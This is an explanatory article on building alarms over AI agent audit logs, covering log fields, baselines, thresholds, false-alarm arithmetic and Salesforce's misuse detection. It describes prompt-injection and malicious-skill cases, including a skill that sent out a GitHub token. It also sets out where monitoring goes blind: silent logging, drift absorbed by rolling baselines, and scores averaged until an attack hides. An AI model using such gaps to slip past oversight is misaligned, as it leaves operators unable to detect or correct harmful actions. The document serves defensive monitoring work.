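# Alarms on AI agent audit logs: tool-call rates, denied access, secret reads and model cost

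## What an AI agent's audit log records and what an alarm does with it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses actions and other software carries them out. A customer-support agent might look up an order, check the refund rules and pay the customer back. Each of these steps is a tool call, a request the model writes for the other software to run, such as a search, a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or a database query. The software returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. One run of this loop on one task or conversation is a session, which may contain a few tool calls or thousands.

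An audit log, or audit stream, is a continuous record of an agent's actions that shows who acted, on what, when and with what result. An alarm is a rule that checks this record and notifies someone when a certain pattern appears. Choosing the pattern is hard because agents routinely do harmless things that look harmful, such as reading configuration files, fetching passwords and running into permission errors.

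Without the log, an operator often cannot tell that an agent was involved. *13 million tool calls* describes how Elastic, which makes search and security software, gave hundreds of its developers a coding agent and then realized it had no record of what the agent did on their laptops. The agent ran under each developer's own account, so the company's security software could not distinguish its commands from the developer's. Elastic wrote a short script that the coding tool, Cursor, runs at every tool call. In about two months the script logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. An investigator can now check whether a person typed a suspicious command or a model generated it, perhaps after reading instructions that someone had planted in a file (prompt injection). Elastic's staff had expected most of the logged calls to be shell commands, but file reads outnumbered them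 by roughly four to one.

### One record, field by field

In the invented record below, a support agent at an online shop tried to read a customer's card number during a refund, and a permission rule blocked the attempt.

| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-12-01 10:42:07 UTC | Puts events in order and allows a count per minute or hour |
| Session | s-7f31 | Gathers everything from the same run |
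| Agent | refund-agent-2 | Identifies the agent itself |
| On behalf of | m.okafor | Identifies the employee who started the session |
| Tool | customer_records.read | Names the program the model asked for |
| Arguments | customer 48213, card_number | Gives the exact request |
| Decision | denied | Separates an attempt from an action |
| Tokens | 6,140 in, 212 out | Measures the text the model read and wrote, in word fragments |
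| Cost | $0.02 | Prices those tokens |

Real systems rarely keep all of this in one place. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, its coding agent Claude Code logs separate events for the permission decision, the tool's result and the request to the model, and only the model request event includes tokens and cost. A rejected call never runs, so it produces no result event. An operator who counted denied access (attempts that a permission rule or policy blocked) from the result events would therefore always get zero.

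The log also omits tool-call arguments by default. Until an operator turns on a detail setting, a rejected shell command appears as a rejection of "Bash", the shell program, without the command itself. Some denials also occur without any judgment that the call was dangerous. Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier, a second automated check, reviews tool calls. If the request to the classifier times out, the software denies the call and marks the verdict "unavailable". An outage can therefore look like a burst of forbidden attempts unless the alarm also checks the verdict field.

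Published lists of fields differ, and the differences limit which alarms are possible. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, recommends recording a timestamp, trace, agent, session, type of operation, rationale and outcome. Its list omits the user and cost. Elastic's record has fields for the user, command and file path but none for tokens or cost, so it could support an alarm on file reads but not on spending. AWS also tells operators to log successes as well as errors, because nobody can reconstruct a session from errors alone, and to store the log where tampering leaves evidence.

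### Three layers of logging

A company that runs agents in the cloud usually has three logs to draw on.

The cloud control-plane log lists requests to the provider's own services, such as creating a server or changing a permission. Amazon's version is CloudTrail. AWS's *Observability and monitoring* describes it as a log of all API calls (requests from one program to another) with the identity behind them, and recommends it for compliance, security audits and tracking agent and tool usage by role. CloudTrail alone could show an investigator that the refund agent's role fetched a stored password at 10:42, but not the prompt that led to the request or anything the agent did outside Amazon's services, such as reading a file on a laptop.

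A model invocation log records a model's inputs and outputs. AWS lists it, along with the agent's execution trace, as a source for monitoring behavior and troubleshooting failures. On its own, the log can be falsely reassuring. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe a test at the monitoring company Datadog of a malicious "skill", a package of instructions for Claude Code. While the software was still preparing the text for the model, a command in the skill fetched the developer's GitHub login token and sent it to the attacker. The model then read the skill and refused to run it, so the log alone would have shown a correct refusal even though the token had already been sent.

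Agent telemetry records each model request, permission decision and tool call. The invented record comes from this layer, the only one of the three that links a prompt to the action that followed. The agent's own software, or a script attached to it, writes the telemetry, so a broken or altered installation may write nothing. CloudTrail, which is outside the agent's reach, keeps recording.

Records from these layers can be combined only if they share a key. Datadog's team built a detection that looks for two events in one session: a prompt that a filter flagged as an attempt to extract data, and a tool result that contained credentials or certain personal data. Each event can happen innocently on its own, so the rule needs a session field to connect them. Records also need a shared key when one agent hands work to another. AWS warns that teams that don't pass the trace identifier between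 agents end up with fragments that nobody can reassemble. Anthropic handles this in Claude Code by nesting a subagent's records under the tool call that started it, and Microsoft puts a trace ID and a conversation ID on every event that its Azure operations agent logs.

The principal is the identity under which an action is carried out. An agent often acts under an engineer's token or a service account that several programs share. Levine and colleagues therefore want the trace to connect three identities: the person or service that began the work, the agent that requested the action, and the principal that the receiving service authenticated. The link between user and agent is easy to lose. For example, when Claude works in a team's chat channel, it uses an identity that the whole organization shares, and Anthropic warns operators in its documentation not to rely on the user fields to find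 out who made a request.

### When the log is silent

An empty log may mean that nothing happened or that nothing was being recorded. Elastic's deployment tools reported success on every machine while no events arrived, because Cursor reads its logging configuration only at startup and the developers had not restarted it. In a separate failure, Cursor split the logging script's path at a space, so the script silently failed to run.

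Claude Code can fail to send monitoring data for several other reasons. Tracing is off by default. A code repository's settings can turn off log export unless the administrator has locked that setting centrally, and an agent may be working in a repository that a stranger wrote. Recent versions also no longer send an event type that recorded safety checks, so an alarm that depended on it would report no problems from the day of the upgrade.

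So there should be a separate alarm for when agent events stop. Elastic treats it as a signal when a machine stays active but its agent events stop. It also recommends comparing the log with an independent inventory of where agents are installed, because the log alone can't provide that comparison.

### From record to alarm

AWS gives a small complete example in a workshop for people who connect agents to its services. The alarm takes four steps:

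1. Filter: keep only the CloudTrail records with a marker for calls that came through AWS's agent interface.
2. Count: add up the matches in each five-minute window.
3. Compare: check whether the sum exceeds 50. One window above that number is enough.
4. Notify: send a message to a notification channel, which forwards it to its subscribers.

The threshold of 50 is static, meaning it stays the same whatever the normal level is. The filter has no field for the agent, so the rule counts all agents' calls together. Six agents making nine calls each (54 calls) would set off the alarm even if none did anything unusual, while one agent that jumped from 2 calls to 45 would not if the others were idle. The rule also counts each time window separately, so 40 calls in the last minute of one window and 40 in the first minute of the next would not set it off, even though that makes 80 calls in two minutes.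 Elastic's example of a signal worth checking uses the machine's own baseline, which is the signal's normal level over an earlier period. If a machine normally shows about four reads of credential files a day, then twenty in an hour, outside the project the agent is working on, would stand out. The next section covers Amazon's formulas for such comparisons.

The notification can be a page, which interrupts a named person on duty and requires a response, or a ticket, which can wait until morning. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* reserves immediate escalation for security anomalies, because people learn to ignore alerts when every alert is treated as equally urgent.

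Counting per agent requires a label on the count, and technical limits restrict which labels are suitable. Monitoring systems store counts as metrics, which are series of numbers over time. *Metric and label naming*, the guidance for Prometheus, a widely used metrics system, cautions that every distinct combination of labels creates a new series. Ten agents, twenty tools and two outcomes make at most 400 series. Adding the session identifier as a label, with 10,000 sessions a day and five tools in each, creates at least 50,000 new series daily, almost none of which will ever receive another number. Grafana Labs' *Use bounded labels* lists session IDs among the values never to use as labels, and a post from the CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, warns that they can crash the metrics server.

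Session identifiers therefore belong in logs and traces. A metric triggers the alarm ("denied calls by the refund agent have tripled"), and the person who receives it searches the log for the sessions responsible. Claude Code attaches the session ID to metrics by default, but the setting that removes it also removes it from traces, where an investigator needs it. It is safer to leave the ID on and drop the label from the metrics before they reach the metrics server.

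The CNCF post recommends an alarm when a single session costs several times the agent's average. For that alarm to work, a program must first compute each session's cost from the log or the trace. Alerting can therefore depend on traces too, so the post's division into metrics for alerting and traces for debugging is a little too neat.

### False alarms and the base rate

A false alarm is an alarm raised by harmless activity, and a missed detection is a harmful session that raises no alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, and it determines whether the people on duty keep reading them.

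Suppose an operator runs 10,000 sessions a day and one of them is bad. The alarm rule detects 99% of bad sessions and fires wrongly on only 1% of harmless ones. That sounds like an excellent rule. But 1% of 9,999 harmless sessions is about 100 false alarms a day, against 0.99 true ones:

precision = 0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 1%

At ten minutes per alarm, checking takes almost seventeen hours a day to find one bad session. Improving detection barely helps, because precision would still be 1% even with a perfect detection rate. The operator would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 10,000 harmless sessions to raise precision to 50%.

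Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate limits the performance of an intrusion detection system. The fallacy is to assume that 99% of a detector's alarms are true because it is 99% accurate, ignoring how rare attacks are. Most alarms can be false even when attacks are much more common. In an example from UT Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of connections are attacks and the detector is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 connections, it flags 9 of the 10 attacks and 99 of the 990 valid connections, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

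The number of false alarms depends as much on how many checks a rule makes as on its false alarm rate. A rule that checks each agent every five minutes makes 288 checks per agent per day. If 1% of those checks raise false alarms, that is nearly three per agent per day, or almost 300 for a hundred agents.

The rate of one bad session in 10,000 is an assumption, and precision depends on it. If an attack affected 100 of the day's 10,000 sessions, the same rule would raise 99 true alarms and 99 false ones. Precision would rise from 1% to 50%, and the number of alarms would roughly double.

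Requiring two conditions in the same session, as Datadog's detection does, can lower the false alarm rate. If 1% of harmless sessions met each condition and the two were independent, one harmless session in 10,000 would meet both. The operator would then get about one false alarm a day, and roughly half of all alarms would be true. But the conditions are probably not independent, since a session in which an engineer asks an agent to find and replace leaked passwords may well meet both.

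## Amazon's published thresholds: why alarms follow changes in a rate

Amazon's 2026 guidance for teams that run agents contains numbers that an operator can copy into an alarm. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of normal activity before setting any threshold, because detectors with too little history raise false alarms and people stop trusting them. Some of its thresholds are multiples of a normal level, and others use the standard deviation (σ), a measure of how widely values scatter around their average.

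| Signal | Amazon's threshold |
|---|---|
| Key cost metrics, such as tokens per session or tool-call frequency | Warning at 2σ, critical at 3σ |
| Burst of tool calls | 3 times the baseline rate |
| Tokens used by an agent stuck in a reasoning loop | 5 times the session average |
| Growth of the agent's stored memory | 2 times per hour |
| Cost of a workflow that involves several agents | 2 times the historical average |

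AWS calls the multiples "reasonable initial thresholds" and says they catch runaway behavior early enough to help prevent material costs. It offers no data to support this, and reports neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate for any of the numbers. The further reading consists of product documentation, code samples and other AWS guidance. The thresholds come from the Agentic AI Lens, AWS guidance with 150 best practices. In the lens's *Conclusion*, AWS attributes the practices to the experience of teams that have run agents in production, and advises readers to treat the implementation guidance as a starting point. That experience may well be good, but outsiders can't check it. Operators should expect to change the 3 and the 5, which are informed guesses.

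There are stronger reasons to compare an agent's activity with its own past than to set the alarm at any particular multiple of its past level. The comparison also has limits, some of which appear in Amazon's documentation.

### Four rules that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agent averages 100 tool calls an hour, with a standard deviation of 40. One day it makes 110 calls between 9 and 10 a.m., then 340 in each of the next two hours. Let x be the count for the current hour, p the count for the previous hour, and μ and σ the baseline mean and standard deviation.

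| Rule | Alarm if | 10 to 11 o'clock | 11 to 12 o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | x > 500 | 340, no alarm | 340, no alarm |
| Ratio to baseline | x / μ > 3 | 3.4, alarm | 3.4, alarm |
| Standard-deviation score | (x − μ) / σ > 3 | 6, alarm | 6, alarm |
| Change since the previous window | (x − p) / p > 200% | 209%, alarm | 0%, no alarm |

An alarm on a fixed total, such as the 50 calls in five minutes in AWS's *CloudWatch Monitoring* workshop, is easy to set up because it needs no past data, but without that data it is also easy to choose the wrong number.

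The change rule is most often mistaken for a baseline rule. Trent's *Watching the Watchers* recommends an alarm on a spike of more than 200% within five minutes. Datadog defines percentage change so that a rise from 2 to 4 is 100%, which makes a 200% rise a tripling. Amazon's threshold for tool calls uses the same factor, but it compares the current rate with an average over weeks, while Trent's compares it with the rate a few minutes earlier. In the example, the change rule fires at the start of the abnormal period and then stops, although the agent is still making more than three times its usual number of calls. The rule also fires on ordinary bursts. Trent notes that an agent may make 500 calls in 30 seconds during a legitimate task and then do nothing for hours, and comparing adjacent windows would flag the start of every such task. For most agents, a useful rate-of-change alarm compares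 the current rate with days or weeks of history.

The ratio and the score both do that, but they disagree about erratic agents. The two are related by a simple formula:

score = (ratio − 1) × μ / σ

A tripled rate scores exactly 3 when σ is two-thirds of the average. For an agent that averages 12 tool calls per session with a σ of 4, the score rule turns critical above 24 calls, while the ratio rule fires at 37. If σ is 20, the score rule turns critical only above 72 calls, so a session with 60 calls gets only a warning under that rule. AWS recommends both kinds of alarm for tokens per session but doesn't discuss how they overlap. A rate five times the average scores 3 when σ is one and a third times the average. If σ is lower than that and both alarms measure single sessions, the 3σ alarm fires before the 5x detector.

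*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' most expensive runs of a problem generally cost about twice as much as their cheapest, and that token use also varied widely between problems. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured only a 1.34-fold spread when it reran identical task descriptions, though it cites earlier work in which two identical runs differed by a factor of 30. Five times the average is therefore well above the usual variation between runs of one task.

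Mixing tasks in one baseline is a bigger problem. Suppose 95% of an agent's sessions are refund questions that use 5,000 tokens each and 5% are long reports that use 60,000. The session average is 7,750 tokens, so the 5x alarm fires above 38,750. Every report sets it off, but a refund session stuck in a loop at 35,000 tokens, seven times the normal amount, doesn't. The operator needs a separate baseline for each type of task. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* makes the same argument about types of agent. It says a generic threshold will either raise false alarms or miss real problems, because an agent that answers questions from documents behaves so differently from one that writes code. It suggests tracking outbound email volume for a support agent and commit rates for a coding agent.

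The 2σ and 3σ thresholds also need checking against the number of tests. If an agent's counts followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of harmless windows would lie more than 2σ above the average and about 0.13% more than 3σ above it. With a check every five minutes, a hundred agents would produce roughly 655 false warnings and 39 false critical alarms a day. Warnings at 2σ are therefore too frequent to page anyone, and even the critical alarms would keep someone busy. Bursty counts can produce many more false alarms. For an arbitrary distribution, the only guarantee is that no more than 10% of windows lie 3σ or more above the average.

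One way to reduce the number of alarms is to alert only when a metric has stayed above its threshold for, say, five minutes, as Matson suggests in *Alerting 101*. This filters out brief spikes, but it also delays the alarm, and an agent can do a lot in five minutes.

### How an anomaly band learns the working week

An alarm based on a single average works badly for an agent whose workload follows office hours. Suppose a support agent makes 310 calls an hour during nine working hours on weekdays and 20 an hour the rest of the time. Its weekly average is about 98 calls an hour, so an alarm set at three times the average fires above 293, which means it fires throughout every working day. If someone misuses the agent at three in the morning and it makes 200 calls in an hour, ten times the normal number for that hour, the alarm doesn't fire.

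An anomaly band solves this by giving every hour its own expected value. In the simplest version, the expected count for Tuesday at 10 o'clock is the average of earlier Tuesdays at 10 o'clock, and the band extends a chosen number of standard deviations to either side:

alarm if count > expected count for this hour + k × σ for this hour

With k = 3, an expected count of 20 and a σ of 8, the upper edge at 3 a.m. is 44, so 200 calls is far above it. At 10 a.m., the expected count is 310 and σ is 50, which puts the edge at 460, so an ordinary morning does not set off the alarm.

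CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, builds its bands with a machine-learning model. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the model accounts for hourly, daily and weekly patterns as well as longer trends, and retrains as the metric changes. The operator chooses the width of the band and whether values above it, below it or both raise an alarm. An alarm on values below the band can also reveal that logging has stopped.

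The model trains on at most two weeks of data, so each hour of the week appears at most twice, which is little data for estimating a spread. Datadog's *Anomaly Monitor* requires at least three weeks of history for a weekly pattern and may use up to six. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* also sets a minimum of three weeks. Amazon recommends a baseline of two to four weeks, but the CloudWatch band uses no more than two. The extra weeks help only an operator who calculates averages and multiples separately.

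Two weeks is also too short to capture a monthly cycle. Trent describes an inventory agent that normally makes 50 calls a minute but may legitimately make 500 during month-end processing. By the next month-end, the previous one has dropped out of the training data, so each peak would fall outside the band. AWS's *Operationalizing CloudWatch Anomaly Detection* says the model can't handle one-time events such as Black Friday either. Operators can exclude such periods from training, which keeps the peak from distorting later bands but doesn't prevent the alarm on the day. To prevent it, they need a second condition that withholds the alarm during a known event. Matson recommends such composite rules for deviations with a routine explanation.

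AWS explains that the model reflects any spikes from the previous 14 days in the band, and those spikes can include abuse. After a sudden jump from 1 to 1,000, the band usually takes several hours to adapt, which AWS mentions as a source of false alarms. The delay also limits how long a security team has to notice abuse, because a stolen credential that has been in heavy use since midnight may look normal by lunchtime.

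Datadog lets operators choose how quickly its anomaly detection adapts to a new level. The "agile" algorithm adapts so quickly that, in Datadog's example of an hour-long anomaly, it began to treat the anomaly as normal and then flagged the return to the original level. The "robust" algorithm kept its predictions steady through the same hour, but it takes longer to adjust to an intended change, such as a new software version. The robust algorithm looks like the better choice for misuse alarms, since a few extra false alarms after a planned release are easy to explain.

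Amazon also applies baselines directly to its audit log, through a feature called CloudTrail Insights. The feature compares the rate of API calls, and the rate of calls that end in errors, with the average of daily baselines over roughly the seven preceding days. It originally covered only management events, such as changes to permissions. AWS (2025) extended it to data events, so a surge in deletions of stored files can now raise an alarm. Agents that work mainly with data could do much of their damage through the calls that data events record.

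### Growth and the runaway session

Suppose a support agent handles 200 sessions a day and makes 12 tool calls in each, or 2,400 calls a day. The operator sets a fixed alarm at 5,000 calls a day, about twice the normal level.

| Day | Sessions | Total calls | Alarm at 5,000 | Calls per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | 2,400 | No | 12 |
| After growth | 1,000 | 12,000 | Yes, every day | 12 |
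| One runaway session | 200 | 2,448 | No | 60 in one session, 12 in the others |

The agent becomes popular and handles 1,000 sessions a day. Its behavior hasn't changed, but the alarm has fired every day since traffic passed 416 sessions a day. If one session gets stuck on a day with 200 sessions and makes 60 calls, it adds 48 calls to the day's total, an increase of 2%. Those 60 calls are five times the baseline for a session, so a 3x rule applied to each session would fire at the 37th call, while the session was still running. The fixed alarm would fire only if 55 sessions got stuck this way in one day, more than a quarter of that day's sessions. Raising the threshold to 15,000 to stop the daily alarms would make the fixed alarm even less sensitive to stuck sessions.

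The numbers are invented, but the problem is worse in real traffic. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) counted 5,816 tool calls in 153 sessions at a workshop for curators of scientific data, or about 38 per session. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) has production traces of 35,037 coding agent sessions in 24 hours, and of 141,376 search agent sessions. At 12 calls each, the coding agent's sessions would make about 420,000 calls, so 48 extra calls would add about 0.01%. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* warns that monitoring only generic infrastructure metrics lets an agent's escalation hide in aggregate noise.

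An alarm based on a multiple of the baseline needs to divide calls by the number of sessions, or growth alone can set it off. If the company grew from 200 to 1,000 sessions within a week or two, its daily total would reach five times the baseline, and a 3x alarm on that total would fire just as the fixed one did. AWS's threshold of three times "baseline rate" gives no unit, so an operator could follow it exactly and still count calls per day across all sessions.

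Averages can also hide the runaway session, which raises that day's average only from 12 to 12.24 calls per session. CloudWatch builds each band for one metric and one statistic, so a band on the average would miss the session. The operator needs a program that counts the calls in each session and compares every count with the baseline. The small custom detectors that AWS recommends for its multiples can do this.

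The per-session rule also produces many false alarms at high volume, because most sessions are harmless. If only one harmless session in a thousand exceeded the threshold, the search agent above would produce about 141 false alarms a day. A busier agent therefore needs a threshold set at a higher multiple.

The per-session rule also can't detect too many normal sessions. Trent describes a data analysis agent that someone accidentally configured to run every five minutes instead of once a day. That is 288 runs a day, and each may have been normal. The growth from 200 to 1,000 sessions could come from new customers or from someone else using the company's credentials. The number of sessions therefore needs its own baseline, preferably for each user or service that can start them. When that number rises, a ticket is usually enough, since the person who reads it can often find out within minutes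 whether the company has launched something.

### Slow drift

Suppose the number of calls per session rises by 10% a week. After eight weeks it has more than doubled, from 12 to almost 26, although no five-minute window differs noticeably from the one before. How large the change looks depends on the comparison:

| This week's level compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The previous week | 1.10 |
| The average of the previous two weeks | 1.15 |
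| The average of the previous four weeks | 1.26 |
| The level eight weeks earlier | 2.14 |

With a rolling baseline, the ratio stays the same however long the growth continues, so a 3x alarm measured against the previous four weeks would not fire even after a year.

Amazon's documents disagree about how CloudWatch's dynamic bands handle drift. AWS's guidance on behavior monitoring says the bands catch drift that static thresholds miss. Its post on operating the bands presents it as an advantage that they adapt to slow, long-term trends without anyone adjusting the thresholds. The second description is more convincing, because a model that retrains every few days on two weeks of data will absorb a change that takes two months. Microsoft says of its equivalent product that slow changes in behavior probably won't trigger an alert. A static threshold can do better. With 200 sessions a day and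 10% growth a week, the daily total passes 5,000 in the eighth week, so the fixed alarm catches the drift, even though it was useless against customer growth.

The remedy is to keep an old baseline alongside the rolling one. The rolling baseline is still necessary because, as AWS points out, a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. AWS recommends updating baselines weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. Once a week, a second rule can compare calls per session with the level eight weeks earlier and open a ticket if the ratio exceeds 1.5. In the example, it would do so in the fifth week. Datadog's change alerts can look back a month, and over that period the same drift would appear as a rise of about 50%.

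The ratio for this slower rule shouldn't be much lower than 1.5. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that reducing a full task specification to a plain prose description raised token use by 29.7%. A team could cause a drift of that size just by writing less detailed instructions. Whoever receives the ticket should first look for changes to the prompts, the model or the mix of tasks.

AWS describes five levels of maturity in cost governance. Alarms at 2σ and 3σ belong to the third level, and at the fifth, thresholds refresh automatically from rolling baselines. An operator at the fifth level who discards the old baselines loses the easiest way to notice drift. AWS does recommend a separate check on each agent's bill for gradual escalation, which helps detect drift that raises costs.

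### Small baselines and new agents

Ratios are misleading when the normal count is close to zero. Matson gives the example of a server whose errors rise from one to three per second, a trivial increase that is large as a percentage, and recommends a fixed threshold in such cases.

Using standard deviations instead of a ratio doesn't help when denials are rare. If an agent had one denied access in the past 14 days, its baseline is 0.07 a day, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. One more denial today gives a ratio of 14 and a score of 3.6, which is critical under both of Amazon's methods. If the baseline has no denials, both formulas divide by zero.

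Chance alone can produce large ratios when counts are low. If an agent averages two calls of some kind per hour, and the calls arrive independently, it will make seven or more in about 0.45% of hours. A 3x rule that checks a hundred such agents every hour would raise about 11 false alarms a day. For an agent that averages 50 calls an hour, the same rule would practically never fire by chance. Real agents make calls in bursts, so the false alarm rate at low counts is probably higher than calculated here.

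A minimum count takes care of most of it:

alarm if x / μ > 3 and x ≥ 20

An agent that goes from two calls to seven no longer raises an alarm, and one that goes from 12 to 60 still does. The minimum should reflect how much harm the calls can do. Nineteen extra searches rarely matter, but if 19 extra payments would, the operator must lower the minimum or use a different rule.

A new agent has no baseline. Microsoft's dynamic thresholds raise no alert for a new resource until enough data is available, and Datadog's two seasonal algorithms show no band during the first few cycles. CloudWatch can start with less than its full two weeks of data, though AWS recommends at least three days. Baseline alarms are therefore weakest in an agent's first weeks, when its operators know least about it. A major change to the model or the prompt can cause the same problem for an old agent, because its past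 data no longer matches its behavior.

An operator who has no baseline for a new agent can use two substitutes. Trent recommends running each agent in a sandbox before deployment and recording its usual number of calls per minute, the services it contacts and its error rate. These figures can serve as a provisional baseline, although test tasks are often tidier than real ones. The operator can also compare the new agent with similar ones that are already running, which Matson calls outlier detection. Matson advises against this for groups whose members differ, so a new refund agent should be compared only with other refund agents. Until the baseline exists, the operator has to rely mainly on a fixed ceiling.

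### When a fixed count is right

A fixed count is better than any baseline in two situations. AWS therefore overgeneralizes when it argues in a security post that static rules designed for human activity can't keep up with agents, and calls for "living baselines" instead.

An alarm needs no history of past activity when the expected number of events is zero. Trent's list includes an alarm on calls to administrative functions by agents that have no administrative role. Waiting for a second such call would gain little. Matson likewise recommends alerts on single events for forbidden activity.

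The expectation of zero must come from the agent's job or permissions, however, and not just from an empty log. If an action did not occur in 2,800 sessions (two weeks at 200 a day), its true frequency could still be as high as about one in 930 sessions, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that frequency, it would occur harmlessly roughly every five days. The first occurrence of an action therefore justifies a page if the agent has no reason ever to take it, and a ticket if the action has merely never been seen before.

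The other situation is a hard limit on harm or spending. Suppose a shop can afford to lose $2,000 a day to mistaken refunds. The refund agent's limit then depends on that amount, regardless of what the agent paid out last month. If business grows, a manager can raise the limit. A limit set from a baseline would rise automatically, even if the growth came from a thief slowly increasing fraudulent refunds.

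Limits like these work best as controls that stop the agent. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day, along with a cap on tool calls per session. Software outside the agent's control checks these limits before each call, so a manipulated prompt can't make the agent bypass them. AWS recommends slowing an agent down as it approaches its daily budget and cutting off only individual runaway sessions. The timing of the check matters as much as the limit because, as Microsoft points out, a monthly budget cap trips only after the run that overspent has finished.

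A ceiling has to be high enough for the longest legitimate session, so it gives poor early warning. If the support agent is allowed up to 100 calls per session, the session stuck at 60 calls never reaches the limit, while the ratio rule flags it at the 37th call. But the ceiling works from the agent's first day, and it still works after two months of drift have raised the baseline.

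## Salesforce's agent platform: 1.8 million prompts and fewer than 30 alerts a day

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets them build AI agents that work with those records. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk at the [un]prompted security conference in San Francisco in March 2026, two of Salesforce's security data scientists explained how they look for abuse of these agents (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026). They said their system filters about 1.8 million prompts a day down to fewer than 30 alerts, without reading any customer's prompts. The speakers gave results, which Amazon did not publish with its thresholds, but the written accounts of the talk don't include Salesforce's thresholds.

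Two separate write-ups give those figures and the same 14-day warm-up for new agents. Most other details come from a third party's summary of the transcript, also called *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*. The summary gets Huang's surname wrong, so it may contain other small errors. The recording is on the conference's YouTube channel, according to Handelman, in *[un]prompted 2026*.

### Watching what agents do

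The system monitors about 55,000 customer organizations. More than 12,000 agents are active on a typical day, or roughly 150 prompts per agent. Customers design these agents, so Salesforce can't know in advance what each one should do.

Salesforce treats prompts as customer data that its security team can't inspect. The team therefore works from records of which user started each agent, which queries the agent ran and which data it read.

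The speakers argued that a prompt filter would miss a lot because it examines the conversation, while the damage happens in the database queries and other calls that follow. A harmless-looking question can lead an agent to read far more data than the user should get.

The system is mainly meant to detect people who use an agent's legitimate abilities for a harmful purpose, rather than attacks that exploit flaws in the platform, such as badly configured permissions. For example, a departing salesperson might ask an agent for every customer's phone number. If the salesperson has permission to see each record, no rule blocks the request, and an alarm on denied access does not go off.

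The ban on reading prompts can make it hard to tell why an agent acted, because the same actions can have different explanations. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes a product that does read prompts. Google's system, in private preview in September 2026, first scans all traffic for statistical anomalies, and a language model then examines the flagged sessions in depth. Operators must log prompts and responses to use it. In Pogorelec's example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until the agent has fetched the entire catalog, with no error and no explicit policy violation. Salesforce's features could show that the agent had read an unusual share of the data, and the wording of the requests might also show why.

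### From three baselines to one priority

The method has four steps:

1. Record each action with the user who started the session and the agent that carried it out.
2. Calculate features for each session, such as the number of database calls and how rarely agents read the fields involved.
3. Compare each feature with separate baselines for the user, the agent and the organization, and express the difference in standard deviations.
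4. Combine the deviations into one priority, and raise an alert if it is high enough.

Salesforce's early engineering logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it. The speakers advised security teams to work with engineers early to get the missing information into the logs.

The features cover different kinds of theft. An agent that copies a customer list makes many database calls or reads an unusually large share of the available data. The share matters because 300 records can be a small company's entire list or a tiny part of a large company's. An agent that looks up one executive's bank details may make only one call, but it reads a field that agents rarely read. The system also uses Salesforce's labels for fields that contain personal data.

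Separate baselines help because a number that is odd for a person may be normal for the agent that the person is using. Suppose that an employee's session makes 45 database calls. The figures here are invented:

| Baseline | Usual calls per session | σ | Score for 45 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| The organization | 15 | 12 | 2.5 |
| A reporting agent | 40 | 10 | 0.5 |
| An order-lookup agent | 6 | 3 | 13 |

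The written summaries don't include the formula for combining scores, but a simple average shows the effect. The average of the employee's, organization's and agent's scores is 3.3 if the employee used the reporting agent and 7.5 if they used the order-lookup agent. An alarm set at 5 would fire only for the order-lookup agent, while an alarm on the employee's baseline alone would fire for both.

The averaging can also hide an attack. The reporting agent's session would score the same 3.3 if a thief had logged in with the employee's account and used the agent for its normal purpose. False alarms fall partly because the scoring ignores sessions that look odd at only one level.

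An operator at this scale needs a way to combine scores. Even if counts were normally distributed, separate 3σ alarms on thirty features, checked once a day for 12,000 agents, would produce almost 490 false alarms a day. Checking every feature against three baselines would roughly triple that number.

*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, from the same website as the transcript summary, calls an anomaly on all three levels "statistically near-impossible by chance". Like Datadog's two-condition rule, this claim assumes independence, but the same session counts toward all three levels and the baselines overlap. In an organization with only one agent, the agent's baseline and the organization's are the same. Such organizations may be common, since the platform has 12,000 active agents and 55,000 customers.

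Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide for customers who want to build similar detectors, shows how to combine several findings. In its fictional case, an employee who normally reads about 99 rows of data a day, with a standard deviation of 36, reads 4,151 in one day, which gives a deviation score of about 111. The employee also switches from "my contacts" to "all contacts", makes 11 requests in less than a minute and opens a type of record for the first time. The four findings receive risk scores of 10, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. The guide suggests adding these scores together using weights that each customer chooses. With equal weights, the overall score would be 8.25, and an analyst would get one alert instead of four.

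The guide's sample code can miss sudden changes in the behavior of very regular agents. If an account's history has no variation, σ is zero, and the code sets the score to zero to avoid dividing by zero. An agent that had read exactly 100 rows every day could then read 100,000 without triggering the row-count alarm, though other detectors might still flag it. Setting a minimum value for σ would fix this.

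### Why the query-complexity score failed

The Salesforce team built a score for query complexity because it expected data thieves to write complicated queries, but the score was a poor guide to abuse. The agents write the queries, so complexity mostly reflects an agent's design and reveals little about what the user wants. A thief can also request all contacts with a very simple query.

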